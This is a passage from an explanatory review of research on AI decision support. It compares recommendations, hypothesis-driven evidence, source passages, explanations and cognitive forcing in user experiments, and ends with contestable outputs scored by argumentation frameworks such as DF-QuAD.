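Recommendation: 0.822q + 0.261(1 − q)

Hypothesis-driven: 0.756q + 0.467(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 the hypothesis-driven group is ahead, at 61% against 54%. The two are equal when q is about 0.76, and at q = 0.9 the recommendation group is ahead, at 77% against 73%. These are calculated figures that Le and colleagues did not observe. The rates would probably change with a better model, because people might trust it more and its remaining errors might be harder to spot. Someone who rightly rejects "medium" for an expensive house can still choose "low".

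In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain their choices in writing. Those in the hypothesis-driven group usually cited the evidence more often than the others did, and some noticed when the evidence made two prices about equally likely. But they didn't always use the evidence well. One participant judged the evidence for "low" and "medium" to be equal and chose "medium" because its bars varied less, although only the total matters.

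For one house, every weight supported "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". The true price was high, but every participant chose "medium". Prudence would have misled them as much as Bluster. All the evidence came from the model that had made the mistake, so participants could check it only against the house's six features and their own knowledge of houses.

### Two tests that found no gain in accuracy

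Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, ran a preregistered test with 375 people in Germany, independently of Miller. Participants saw 20 characteristics of a person, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four people from a pool of 20, for a bonus of up to £6. The model was right about 15 of those 20 people. The evidence showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered the model's estimate, as bars and text, because pretest participants had not understood bars alone. The evaluative group had to click a button to see the evidence for or against.

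| Group | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence shown automatically | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evaluative AI, evidence on request | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, although the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Only 63% of the group opened the evidence in every round, as Miller had feared. When describing how they had decided, participants without AI mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Kornowicz suggests that people may have handed over part of their thinking to the system even though it made no recommendation.

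This null result doesn't rule out a benefit as small as the one in the house-price experiment, because four judgements per person give noisy scores and Kornowicz chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect. The headline result also doesn't compare the groups most similar to those of Le and colleagues, whose recommendation group saw evidence as well and whose hypothesis-driven group did not have to ask for everything it saw. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw evidence automatically did slightly better than people who saw it with a recommendation. That difference could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction as Le and colleagues' result. Having to click may have hurt the evaluative group's performance.

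Benk and Miller also found no difference in accuracy. In their word-puzzle experiment, 290 participants looked for themes in sets of 16 words. One group worked without AI, and the other four had help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Of these four, one group saw only a recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one saw a recommendation with tools for exploring alternative interpretations. The fourth, the hypothesis-driven group, explored the evidence without a recommendation and took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group that saw only a recommendation.

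The designs did differ in their effect on people's criterion for saying that a theme was present. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and a recommendation with tools for exploration by 0.21. In the hypothesis-driven group it was only 0.09 lower, which was not significant. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because it changes which errors people make without changing how many. A forensic analyst with a lower criterion would miss fewer culprits but accuse more innocent people. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but didn't protect them from the shift. Tools for exploration didn't protect them either when the recommendation was still shown, so leaving out the recommendation seems to matter more than adding the tools.

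This result is only suggestive. The hypothesis-driven group and the group with only a recommendation differ by 0.10, with standard errors of 0.06, so the experiment doesn't clearly show a difference between them. The baseline criterion in Benk and Miller's statistical model was also 1.16, which is very cautious on a scale where zero is neutral. If that is close to how people judged without AI, they were missing many themes, and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that shift is a bias or an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A high criterion makes sense for accusing someone of a crime, but perhaps not for ordering a scan.

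The experiments' results on time differ largely because they compare different conditions. Reading evidence takes time, with or without a recommendation. Everyone in Le and colleagues' experiment had evidence to read, including the people who saw a recommendation, while Benk and Miller's quickest group saw only a recommendation. Kornowicz's times fit this explanation, since people spent about 41 seconds with no AI or only a recommendation, and between 52 and 57 seconds whenever evidence was available.

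The model's accuracy may explain much of the other disagreement. At the rates from the house-price experiment, the hypothesis-driven group's lead in appropriate responses is seven points when the model is right half the time, but only about 1.5 points when it is right 70% of the time, as in Benk and Miller's experiment. At Kornowicz's 75%, the lead is close to zero. Experiments of this size would probably miss such small differences. The tasks also differ in how much people could do without the model. Participants could look for a theme by reading the words, but a layperson has little way of knowing how a house's age affects its price, so the house-price participants had more to gain from the model's evidence.

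### Ships and simple cases

*A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) extended weight of evidence to a series of actions. In its example, a car might be heading for a park, a petrol station or a supermarket. Its first moves fit all three destinations and have a weight of zero. When the car turns right, the weight for the park drops to −0.33 and the other two rise to 0.22. Once the car has passed the turn-off for the petrol station, the supermarket has a weight of 0.64 and the petrol station −0.11. For each destination, the display shows the action with the highest weight as evidence for it and the action that lowered the weight most as evidence against it.

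In their experiment, 275 people watching for illegal fishing judged which of three ports a vessel was heading for and whether to send the Coast Guard. The AI was wrong half the time. One group saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and a second group also saw the probability of each possibility. The hypothesis-driven group saw only the evidence for and against each possibility.

For the destination, people who saw the prediction without probabilities did best in both simple scenarios and beat the hypothesis-driven group in one of the four complex ones. The hypothesis-driven group beat them in the other three. Compared with people who saw both the prediction and probabilities, it did significantly better in only one of those three. The results for the Coast Guard decision followed no clear pattern. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that evaluative AI helps with complex decisions, and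 the destination results partly support this. But six scenarios are too few to show what makes a decision complex enough for evaluative AI to help.

The hypothesis-driven group over-relied less on the AI's destinations but under-relied more. Alshehri and colleagues count any wrong decision as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong, so here the lower rate does mean that people chose correctly more often when the AI was wrong. People who saw probabilities took about 15% longer than the hypothesis-driven group. Alshehri and colleagues suspect that the hypothesis-driven participants were faster because, unlike Rudolph's best trainees, they used the evidence to confirm what they already thought and didn't go through every option.

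Participants also found the hypothesis-driven system less predictable than the others, and its explanations less satisfying than those given with a plain prediction. In the house-price experiment, the hypothesis-driven and recommendation groups didn't differ in trust or in how much they wanted to keep using the system. The audience that overwhelmingly chose Prudence was imagining a wise friend, while these participants were using charts and maps. A designer aiming for the highest trust or satisfaction would have little reason to build the hypothesis-driven system.

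### A prediction that clinicians could inspect

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laypeople who made a few decisions online and were not accountable for the results. Miller designed evaluative AI for the opposite situation. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) came closer to it in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, which followed a development team at a Norwegian hospital for 18 months. Three clinicians tried the team's model, which estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video, on nine infants. They saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment.

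The developers expected clinicians to ask how the model worked. Asking the clinicians what explanations they needed produced no useful answers, so the developers showed them predictions without explanations and watched. For the second infant, the model gave a 1% risk of cerebral palsy, although the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what in the video had led to the prediction. The developers later watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. The clinician who had noticed signs of cerebral palsy said almost nothing to explain them and replayed a ten-second clip until her two colleagues saw them too.

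The developers therefore added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. For the third infant, the model gave an overall risk of 8%, but the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. For the eighth infant, the model gave a risk of 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. Their lead clinician asked herself what she had missed, watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further. The infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

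Sporsem and colleagues call the graph evaluative because it lets clinicians compare the prediction with their own assessment, but the system isn't evaluative AI in Miller's strict sense because it gives a prediction and no evidence against it. Unlike users of the house-price display, clinicians can look at the infant's movements themselves and don't have to accept the model's interpretation. But the graph shows only when the model calculated a higher risk, not what caused the increase. The clinicians assumed it was the fist, but it could have been something else. The graph also draws attention away from any stretch of video in which the model missed a real sign.

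The case study shows that experts used the evidence, but not that they made better decisions. Sporsem and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and nine infants would have been too few to do so, since about nine in ten infants in the screening programme turn out not to have cerebral palsy. Clinicians also can't usually make a confident diagnosis until a child is between one and two years old. The developers judged the graph a success because clinicians came to trust and use the predictions, so they were still aiming for trust, even though the graph helps clinicians check the predictions.

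### Professionals and language models

Larger experiments with doctors have mostly tested recommendations. Daneshjou and Ghassemi (2025) report two experiments with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care doctors, who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI and several kinds of explanation, including some from language models. The AI improved their accuracy. But MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the research, reports that people tended to defer more to the model if they saw an explanation before making their own diagnosis. It suggests asking users for a diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other possibilities, which would be close to how Prudence works. It also suggests that evidence can steer people before they have formed a view, even without a recommendation.

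Language models make it easy to build something like Prudence, because a user can name any option and get a fluent case for and against it within seconds. But the user has no likelihood ratio to show how strong each argument is, and the model can also produce a persuasive case against the right option. Language models had a narrower role in the experiments that used them. Benk and Miller showed participants outputs generated in advance, and Kornowicz had a language model turn numerical weights into sentences. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes computational argumentation as a formal basis for such systems, which would also allow several models to supply competing evidence. A second model with different evidence might have given participants a reason to doubt the first in the case of the house whose price misled everyone.

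## Does showing the evidence first help people catch errors?

In the house-price experiment, the evidence came from the same model that made the mistakes. Evidence-first presentation relies on material the model didn't produce, such as a source document, so that users can check the answer against it. A reader who sees in an article that a study took place in Scotland can reject the AI's answer of "Alberta, Canada" without knowing how the AI reached it.

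A designer has to decide what material to show, where to show it and when. It could be the full source, a few passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation. It could be behind a link or in the same window as the answer, and appear before, with or after the answer. Most experiments vary only one of these choices, so a result about passages may depend on how easy the passages were to open.

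### The article, three passages or an explanation

In the wildlife experiment by Irons and colleagues, the AI filled in five fields for each article, such as the study's location and main finding. Clicking a button beside an answer opened the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or an AI-written explanation, depending on the participant's group.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
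|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (H), estimated | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F), estimated | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′), estimated | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c), estimated | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.16 |

The estimates work because 30% of the answers were wrong, so both published percentages depend on the same two unknowns:

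accuracy = 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F)

acceptance = 0.7H + 0.3F

Adding the two lines gives H = (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) / 1.4. For the full article, that is (0.857 + 0.715 − 0.3) / 1.4, or about 0.91, and the second line then gives an F of about 0.26. The estimate of d′ is especially uncertain for explanations, because their H is close to 100%, where z changes quickly. If H were 96% instead of 98% and F stayed the same, d′ would drop from 1.8 to 1.5. Even then, the formats would differ mainly in the criterion.

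That difference still matters to someone with a table to check. Out of 100 facts, 30 of them wrong, a researcher with the full article would catch about 22 errors in 76 minutes, one with passages about 24 in 55 minutes, and one with explanations about 12 in 42 minutes. Compared with explanations, passages catch twice as many errors for 13 more minutes of work. The researcher with passages would also reject about 11 right answers, against one with explanations, and would have to look those up again. (The times are approximate too, since Irons and colleagues timed only the judgements that people got right.)

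The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A second model told to look for mistakes might have done much better, so the result is mainly evidence against using explanations written to justify a given answer.

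People in all three groups trusted the supporting material about equally (5.5 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale), even though explanations raised their trust in the AI that had extracted the facts. Acceptance was correlated with trust in that AI (0.57) but hardly at all with trust in the supporting material (0.06). Asking users whether they trust the citations would therefore reveal very little about whether they are catching errors.

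The format did affect accuracy on harder answers. Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as a location, from synthesised ones, which summarise or list things from several parts of an article. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%, and the false answer claimed a 70% drop in predator sightings. The format made no clear difference to accuracy on simple answers. On synthesised answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, who accepted far more of the answers they saw. People with passages were also less accurate than those with the article, but this difference could be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, but it makes sense that three paragraphs would be enough to check a place name but not a summary.

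Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation, which found that automating the search for information usually helps people, while automating the decision makes them worse at noticing errors. Retrieving passages for people automates the search, and the explanations in this experiment came close to automating the decision.

### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

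The harm from explanations is easier to see when right and wrong ones are counted separately. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written, based on Wikipedia, to fool others, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: ten retrieved paragraphs, an explanation from GPT-3.5, both of these, or two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model, gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

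| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | d′, estimated | c, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The last two columns are again rough estimates. In them, people who reached the same answer as the AI count as having accepted its answer, even if they never saw it.

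Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations took 1.0 minutes per claim while passages took 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who saw only the claim. Some said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the AI. Others found the explanation convincing because it quoted the retrieved passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. People who were not misled by a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, the AI called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then listed facts that confirmed it.

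Sensitivity was much higher with any of the four kinds of material than with none, so the material helped people judge the claims. The four kinds again differed mainly in the criterion.

People who saw the passages along with the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and still followed the AI's verdict 57% of the time when it was wrong. People who saw only the passages reached the same wrong answer 46% of the time. Most people who saw both said they had based their judgement on the passages, so the explanation may have influenced them more than they realised. With only 16 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

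Showing both sides, which resembles evaluative AI with two options, removed most of the damage from wrong explanations but also most of the benefit of right ones. The model could argue well for either side. Given a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, it wrote one explanation that put him third and another that correctly put him fifth. A reader without a source could choose between them only by style. In their written reasons, people most often said they had picked the more convincing side. In about a quarter of cases, both explanations reached the same answer because the model had failed to argue for the wrong one, and people treated the agreement as a sign that the answer was right. A stronger model might not produce this clue.

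These results also give a good reason to show explanations, or even to skip checking altogether. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 78% of the time, at least as often as any of the five groups. And if people's accuracy rates stayed as they are in the table, explanations would overtake passages once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. If the AI was right 95% of the time, people would be right about 84% of the time with explanations, 78% with passages, and 95% if they accepted everything. Current models are much more accurate than GPT-3.5, so a designer who cares only about average accuracy might well leave the passages out. The case for passages is strongest where a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection, or where someone has to find which entries are wrong.

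### Links that few people open

Passages can't help people who don't read them, and the results from Irons and colleagues cover only cases where participants opened enough of the material. The researchers excluded any article for which a participant hadn't done so, and they replaced participants who repeatedly opened too little.

Most commercial chatbots that give sources put them behind links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they first saw an answer from an AI called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Theta was right half the time.

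| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people had nothing to check, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. By the same rough calculation as before, links raised d′ from −0.33 to 0.15 and barely changed c. Explanations mainly lowered c, from about −0.6 to −0.9. This is better evidence for sources than the comparison between passages and explanations, since the links seem to have improved people's judgement as well as their caution. Even with links, people still agreed with most of the wrong answers.

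People also seldom opened the links. They clicked at least one in 22–28% of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked any. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked a link, 24.2% if they had links but didn't click, and 19.5% if they had no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. If they weren't, a little over half of the improvement in cases where Theta was wrong came from the quarter of cases in which somebody opened a link.

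It is less clear why links would help people who ignored them. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower thinking, which is consistent with the extra time people took. But several participants said links made an answer more credible just by being there, and others treated a missing link as a warning sign. Both habits would be dangerous if a system attached links to everything.

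Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the documents in the same window as the AI's answer. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with the AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that opened with a click. This time 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues think easy access was part of the reason. The task was also explicitly about checking facts, and the explanations referred to the documents, both of which may have contributed. No experiment here compared a group that got the documents behind links with a group that got the same documents in the window, so it is unclear how much the position matters.

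People were less likely to open all the evidence when the AI gave a written explanation. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% did so, compared with 83% of people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score. One kind of explanation defended the verdict, and the other described which parts of the evidence made the AI more or less certain. Yet the three groups used the AI's wrong advice about equally often, 35.7% of the time on average, and its right advice 73.4% of the time. Their estimated sensitivity, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 1.0 in every group. Explanations that quote evidence users can open may therefore be less harmful than those Irons and colleagues tested with people who couldn't see the article.

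The 35.7% isn't necessarily better than the 68.2% or more in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the two figures measure different things. Kim's participants had to choose the opposite answer to disagree, while Warren's could choose to "do more research", which doesn't require knowing that the AI is wrong. Warren's participants also chose it for more than a quarter of the right advice. Every group in Warren's experiment had the documents, so it can't show how people would have done without them.

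Warren and colleagues first asked people to say whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. In early trials, people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim so that participants would engage with the AI's output. A designer who wants users to catch errors might have been satisfied with people reading the documents and mostly ignoring the AI, provided the documents were short enough to read.

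A display can also highlight the evidence that most needs reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built a writing assistant that compares each quotation in its output with the source document. It underlines close matches in green, partial ones in yellow and poor ones in red, and clicking on a quotation opens the document at the right place. When 26 creative professionals tried it, the system flagged 84 of 1,340 quotations in yellow or red, and 79 of those were faulty. The model had invented 37 and attributed another 36 to the wrong source.

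Participants hovered over citations about six times as often with the colours as without them, but nearly all the extra hovering was on the coloured underlines, which the plain version didn't have. The average number of documents they opened rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether participants removed the faulty quotations. The researchers also reviewed only the flagged quotations, so they don't know how many bad ones stayed green. Participants trusted the coloured version more, which may be justified if the colours are reliable, but that doesn't show whether anyone caught an error.

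### Looking before the AI answers

The clinicians at the Norwegian hospital decided on treatment before they saw the model's prediction, which is a form of cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing with 199 people. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

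The ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion together with the photograph. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. All three forcing designs are evidence-first in a sense, because people can see the photograph, which is the source material, before they see the suggestion.

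When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing ones. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient on those questions from 8% to 27%. Without any AI, 49% found it, so forcing closed less than half of the gap. For the full decision, including the replacement, forcing reduced over-reliance only slightly, and the reduction was not significant.

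Forcing didn't change overall performance much. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with the ordinary designs. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those questions. Forcing therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The gain on each question the AI got wrong was larger than the loss on each one it got right, but if the AI had been wrong less often, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy.

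People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they performed best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they trusted and preferred least. Forcing was most helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but their trust in the system and willingness to use it were significantly lower with forcing.

Deciding first doesn't guarantee that people will study the AI's reasons afterwards. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used learning as a sign of engagement. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, and later answered a new question that depended on the same fact. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions at the time but learned no more than people who got no help. The same was true of people who made their own choice before seeing the AI's answer.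 Gajos and Mamykina suggest that this last group may simply have accepted or rejected the AI's answer, and that the lower over-reliance in earlier studies may have come from people sticking to their own judgement.

Leaving out the recommendation worked better. In the third experiment, people saw only a fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out which meal it favoured. They made better decisions and also learned, and a repeat with new participants gave the same result. People with a high need for cognition again gained more. The AI in these experiments was always right, so the results don't show that the design helps people catch errors. But someone who has learned which foods are fatty is better placed to notice a mistake later.

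Cognitive forcing with a photograph differs from showing a passage before a verdict, and none of the experiments with text varied that order. Si and colleagues came closest, with a group that saw passages and no verdict. People may also want to choose the order themselves. In an exploratory study, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 readers a browser tool with an automatic fact-checker, a chatbot, the underlying data and a chart builder. Some readers ran the AI first and confirmed its result by hand, some started with the data, and others used both in parallel. The readers relied mainly on charts to check the AI's conclusions.

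### When the evidence is incomplete or misleading

All of these designs work best when the material on screen fairly represents the source. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. In everyday use, the search can miss relevant material, and a system may show only the parts of a document that support its answer.

Si and colleagues found that the ten paragraphs retrieved by the search contained all the necessary sentences for 81.5% of the claims. When any were missing, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people's accuracy also fell. The AI had written its explanations from the same paragraphs, so a user could find that the explanation and the passages fully agreed even though both were incomplete. It is also unclear what users should conclude when evidence is missing. One participant, judging the false claim that the Bee Gees went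 on tour eleven times, found only a couple of tours in the passages and decided that the claim was true.

Irons and colleagues' search had a different weakness. It retrieved passages that shared words with the name of the field and with the AI's answer, so a wrong answer affected which passages people saw. This may have done little harm in their experiment, because people who saw passages accepted the fewest wrong answers. The researchers suspect that people tended to reject an answer when the passages didn't show whether it was right. But a search that is better at finding apparent support for wrong answers could lead people to accept more of them.

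Supporting passages can lose most of their value as a check if the search often finds them for wrong answers too, even when they look just as convincing. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is right 90% of the time, and the search finds a supporting passage for 80% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. An answer with a supporting passage is then right with probability 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.01), or about 99%. An answer without one is still right two times in three, so a user who rejects every unsupported answer will reject many right ones. If the search instead finds apparent support for half of the wrong answers, a supported answer is right about 94% of the time, hardly better than the 90% the user could have assumed without reading anything.

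Numbers can make poor evidence more persuasive. Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents to avoid biasing participants, who tried to guess how reliable each document was. Some said they usually sided with the AI when the evidence contained figures from respectable sources, although they couldn't know where the figures came from. Warren and colleagues warn that selected or out-of-context evidence could be highly persuasive, especially in documents too long for most people to read.

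One of their examples shows how this can happen without intent to mislead. The AI was checking the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said a windmill will "never generate" that energy. The AI correctly judged the claim false, but its explanation also cited the words after the denial as partial support for the claim. Xu and colleagues' matching system would underline that fragment in green because the words appear in the source. A reader who clicked on it would see the rest of the headline.

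## How can an AI output be made open to challenge?

In most interfaces, a reader who notices the misused windmill headline can only ignore the answer or type a complaint, and the next reader will see the same explanation. A contestable output lets the reader dispute how the headline was used, and a rule determines what happens to the verdict if the objection is valid.

### Before the decision and after it

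Suppose an AI advises a bank to refuse a loan because the applicant missed three payments last year. The loan officer can look at the payment history before deciding. If the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name, the officer can correct the mistake and run the assessment again. The applicant, however, usually hears about the decision after the bank has made it, may not know that an AI was involved, and can't change anything on the officer's screen.

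Both of them need four things, in different forms:

| | User, before acting | Affected person, after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visible grounds | The facts and reasons behind the output, with sources | The facts and reasons behind the decision, in plain language |
| A way to dispute one of them | A correction or counterargument on the screen | A reviewer they can reach and a chance to submit evidence |
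| A rule for changing the result | A recalculation that uses the correction | A reviewer with the authority to reverse the decision |
| A record | What the user changed and why | The outcome and the reasons for it |

A challenge to an AI output is only a comment unless there is a rule for how it can change the result. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants noticed when the AI's explanation didn't match the documents, even when it agreed with the AI's verdict. They could then reject the advice or ask for more research, but they couldn't correct the explanation.

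People affected by a decision may never challenge it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users chose not to appeal, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no reply. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that an organisation's decisions are right. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) lists clear and accessible procedures for challenging decisions among its preliminary findings, and notes that different settings probably need different procedures, such as an internal review or a tribunal.

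### Contestability by design

Hirsch and colleagues made contestability a design goal in 2017, for professionals who need to question a system's outputs as part of their work. *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018) reported how 21 counsellors reacted to software that evaluated them. Each counsellor recorded a mock session of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that encourages people to change their behaviour. The software labelled what the counsellor said, for example as an open question or unsolicited advice, and scored qualities such as empathy.

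The 10 novices tended to accept the scores because they seemed objective. The 11 experienced counsellors were more likely to question scores that didn't match their own view of the session. Everyone could go back to the recording, so giving novices access to the evidence behind a score was apparently not enough to make them challenge it. The study relied on interviews and doesn't show whether the counsellors or the software judged the sessions better.

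In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) extended the idea to people affected by automated decisions. He argued that users and third parties should at least be able to get a human to intervene effectively. He also argued that people should be able to challenge a system during its development, when its designers can still change the data and assumptions behind it.

Alfrink and colleagues later combined such proposals into a framework of five system features and six development practices. The features include a way for affected people to request a human review and controls that let a professional override an output. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) notes that nobody had validated the framework and that it gave practitioners little guidance. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues still found in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024) that researchers had evaluated little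 of this work with practitioners.

### Arguments with numbers

Computational argumentation gives a precise rule for how a challenge changes a result. It represents a dispute as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the arguments for and against it are considered. A formula then takes those arguments into account to calculate its final strength.

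One widely used formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". If s is the combined strength of an argument's supporters and a is the combined strength of its attackers, then:

strength = base + (1 − base) × (s − a), if s is at least a

strength = base − base × (a − s), if a is greater than s

Suppose a model is checking the claim that a study took place in Kenya, with a neutral base score of 0.5. The supporting argument, that the paper's authors work in Nairobi, has a strength of 0.8. The attacking argument, that they thank a park authority in Tanzania, has a strength of 0.6. The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60. If the system treats anything above 0.5 as true, it accepts the claim.

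A user then points out that researchers often work abroad, so the authors' address should count for only 0.3. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.35, and the verdict changes to false. The user could instead keep the 0.8 and add a counterargument with a strength of 0.625. This reduces the supporting argument to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.3, which has the same effect on the claim, and it also records a reason that someone else can examine and attack.

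*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) combines this method with language models. A model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores them, and DF-QuAD calculates the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because an attacking argument contained a fallacy. Lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

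This gives the user an explanation that is faithful to the final calculation, because the verdict depends only on the arguments and scores in the network. It also makes the effect of a challenge more predictable than it would be with a chatbot. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument for a claim never weakens the claim, and raising the score of one against it never strengthens the claim. But a valid challenge may still change nothing, because if one supporting argument has a strength of 1, the combined support is also 1, however much the user lowers the others.

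Yin and colleagues propose using argument networks to rank several options in evaluative AI. Unlike weight of evidence, these networks let one piece of evidence count against another. In their medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. A doctor could dispute a test result and see whether the ranking of treatments changes. Their position paper includes no experiments.

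### Who decides that an argument is worth 0.8?

DF-QuAD can't determine whether the authors' address should score 0.8 or 0.3. Yin and colleagues say their proposal assumes that the arguments, the links between them and their scores are already correct. They also say that extracting arguments reliably is still a major obstacle.

In the system that Freedman and colleagues built, a language model assigned the scores. They tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on claims based on medical exam questions. It was right 85% of the time when asked directly. With one argument on each side, the system was right 83% of the time if GPT-4o also gave the claim a base score, but only 74% if the claim started at 0.5 and the arguments alone decided the verdict. Much of the system's accuracy therefore seems to have come from the model's initial confidence in the claim. A user can change the base score, but the system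 gives no argument for it that the user could dispute.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) tested a system that gives a language model credibility scores for its evidence and labels showing which arguments a formal analysis accepts. On questions with conflicting evidence, the full system was right 80.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 78.2% with neither scores nor labels to 76.7% with the labels but no credibility scores. That drop is small, but it suggests that a formal analysis of arguments may not help much without good information about their sources.

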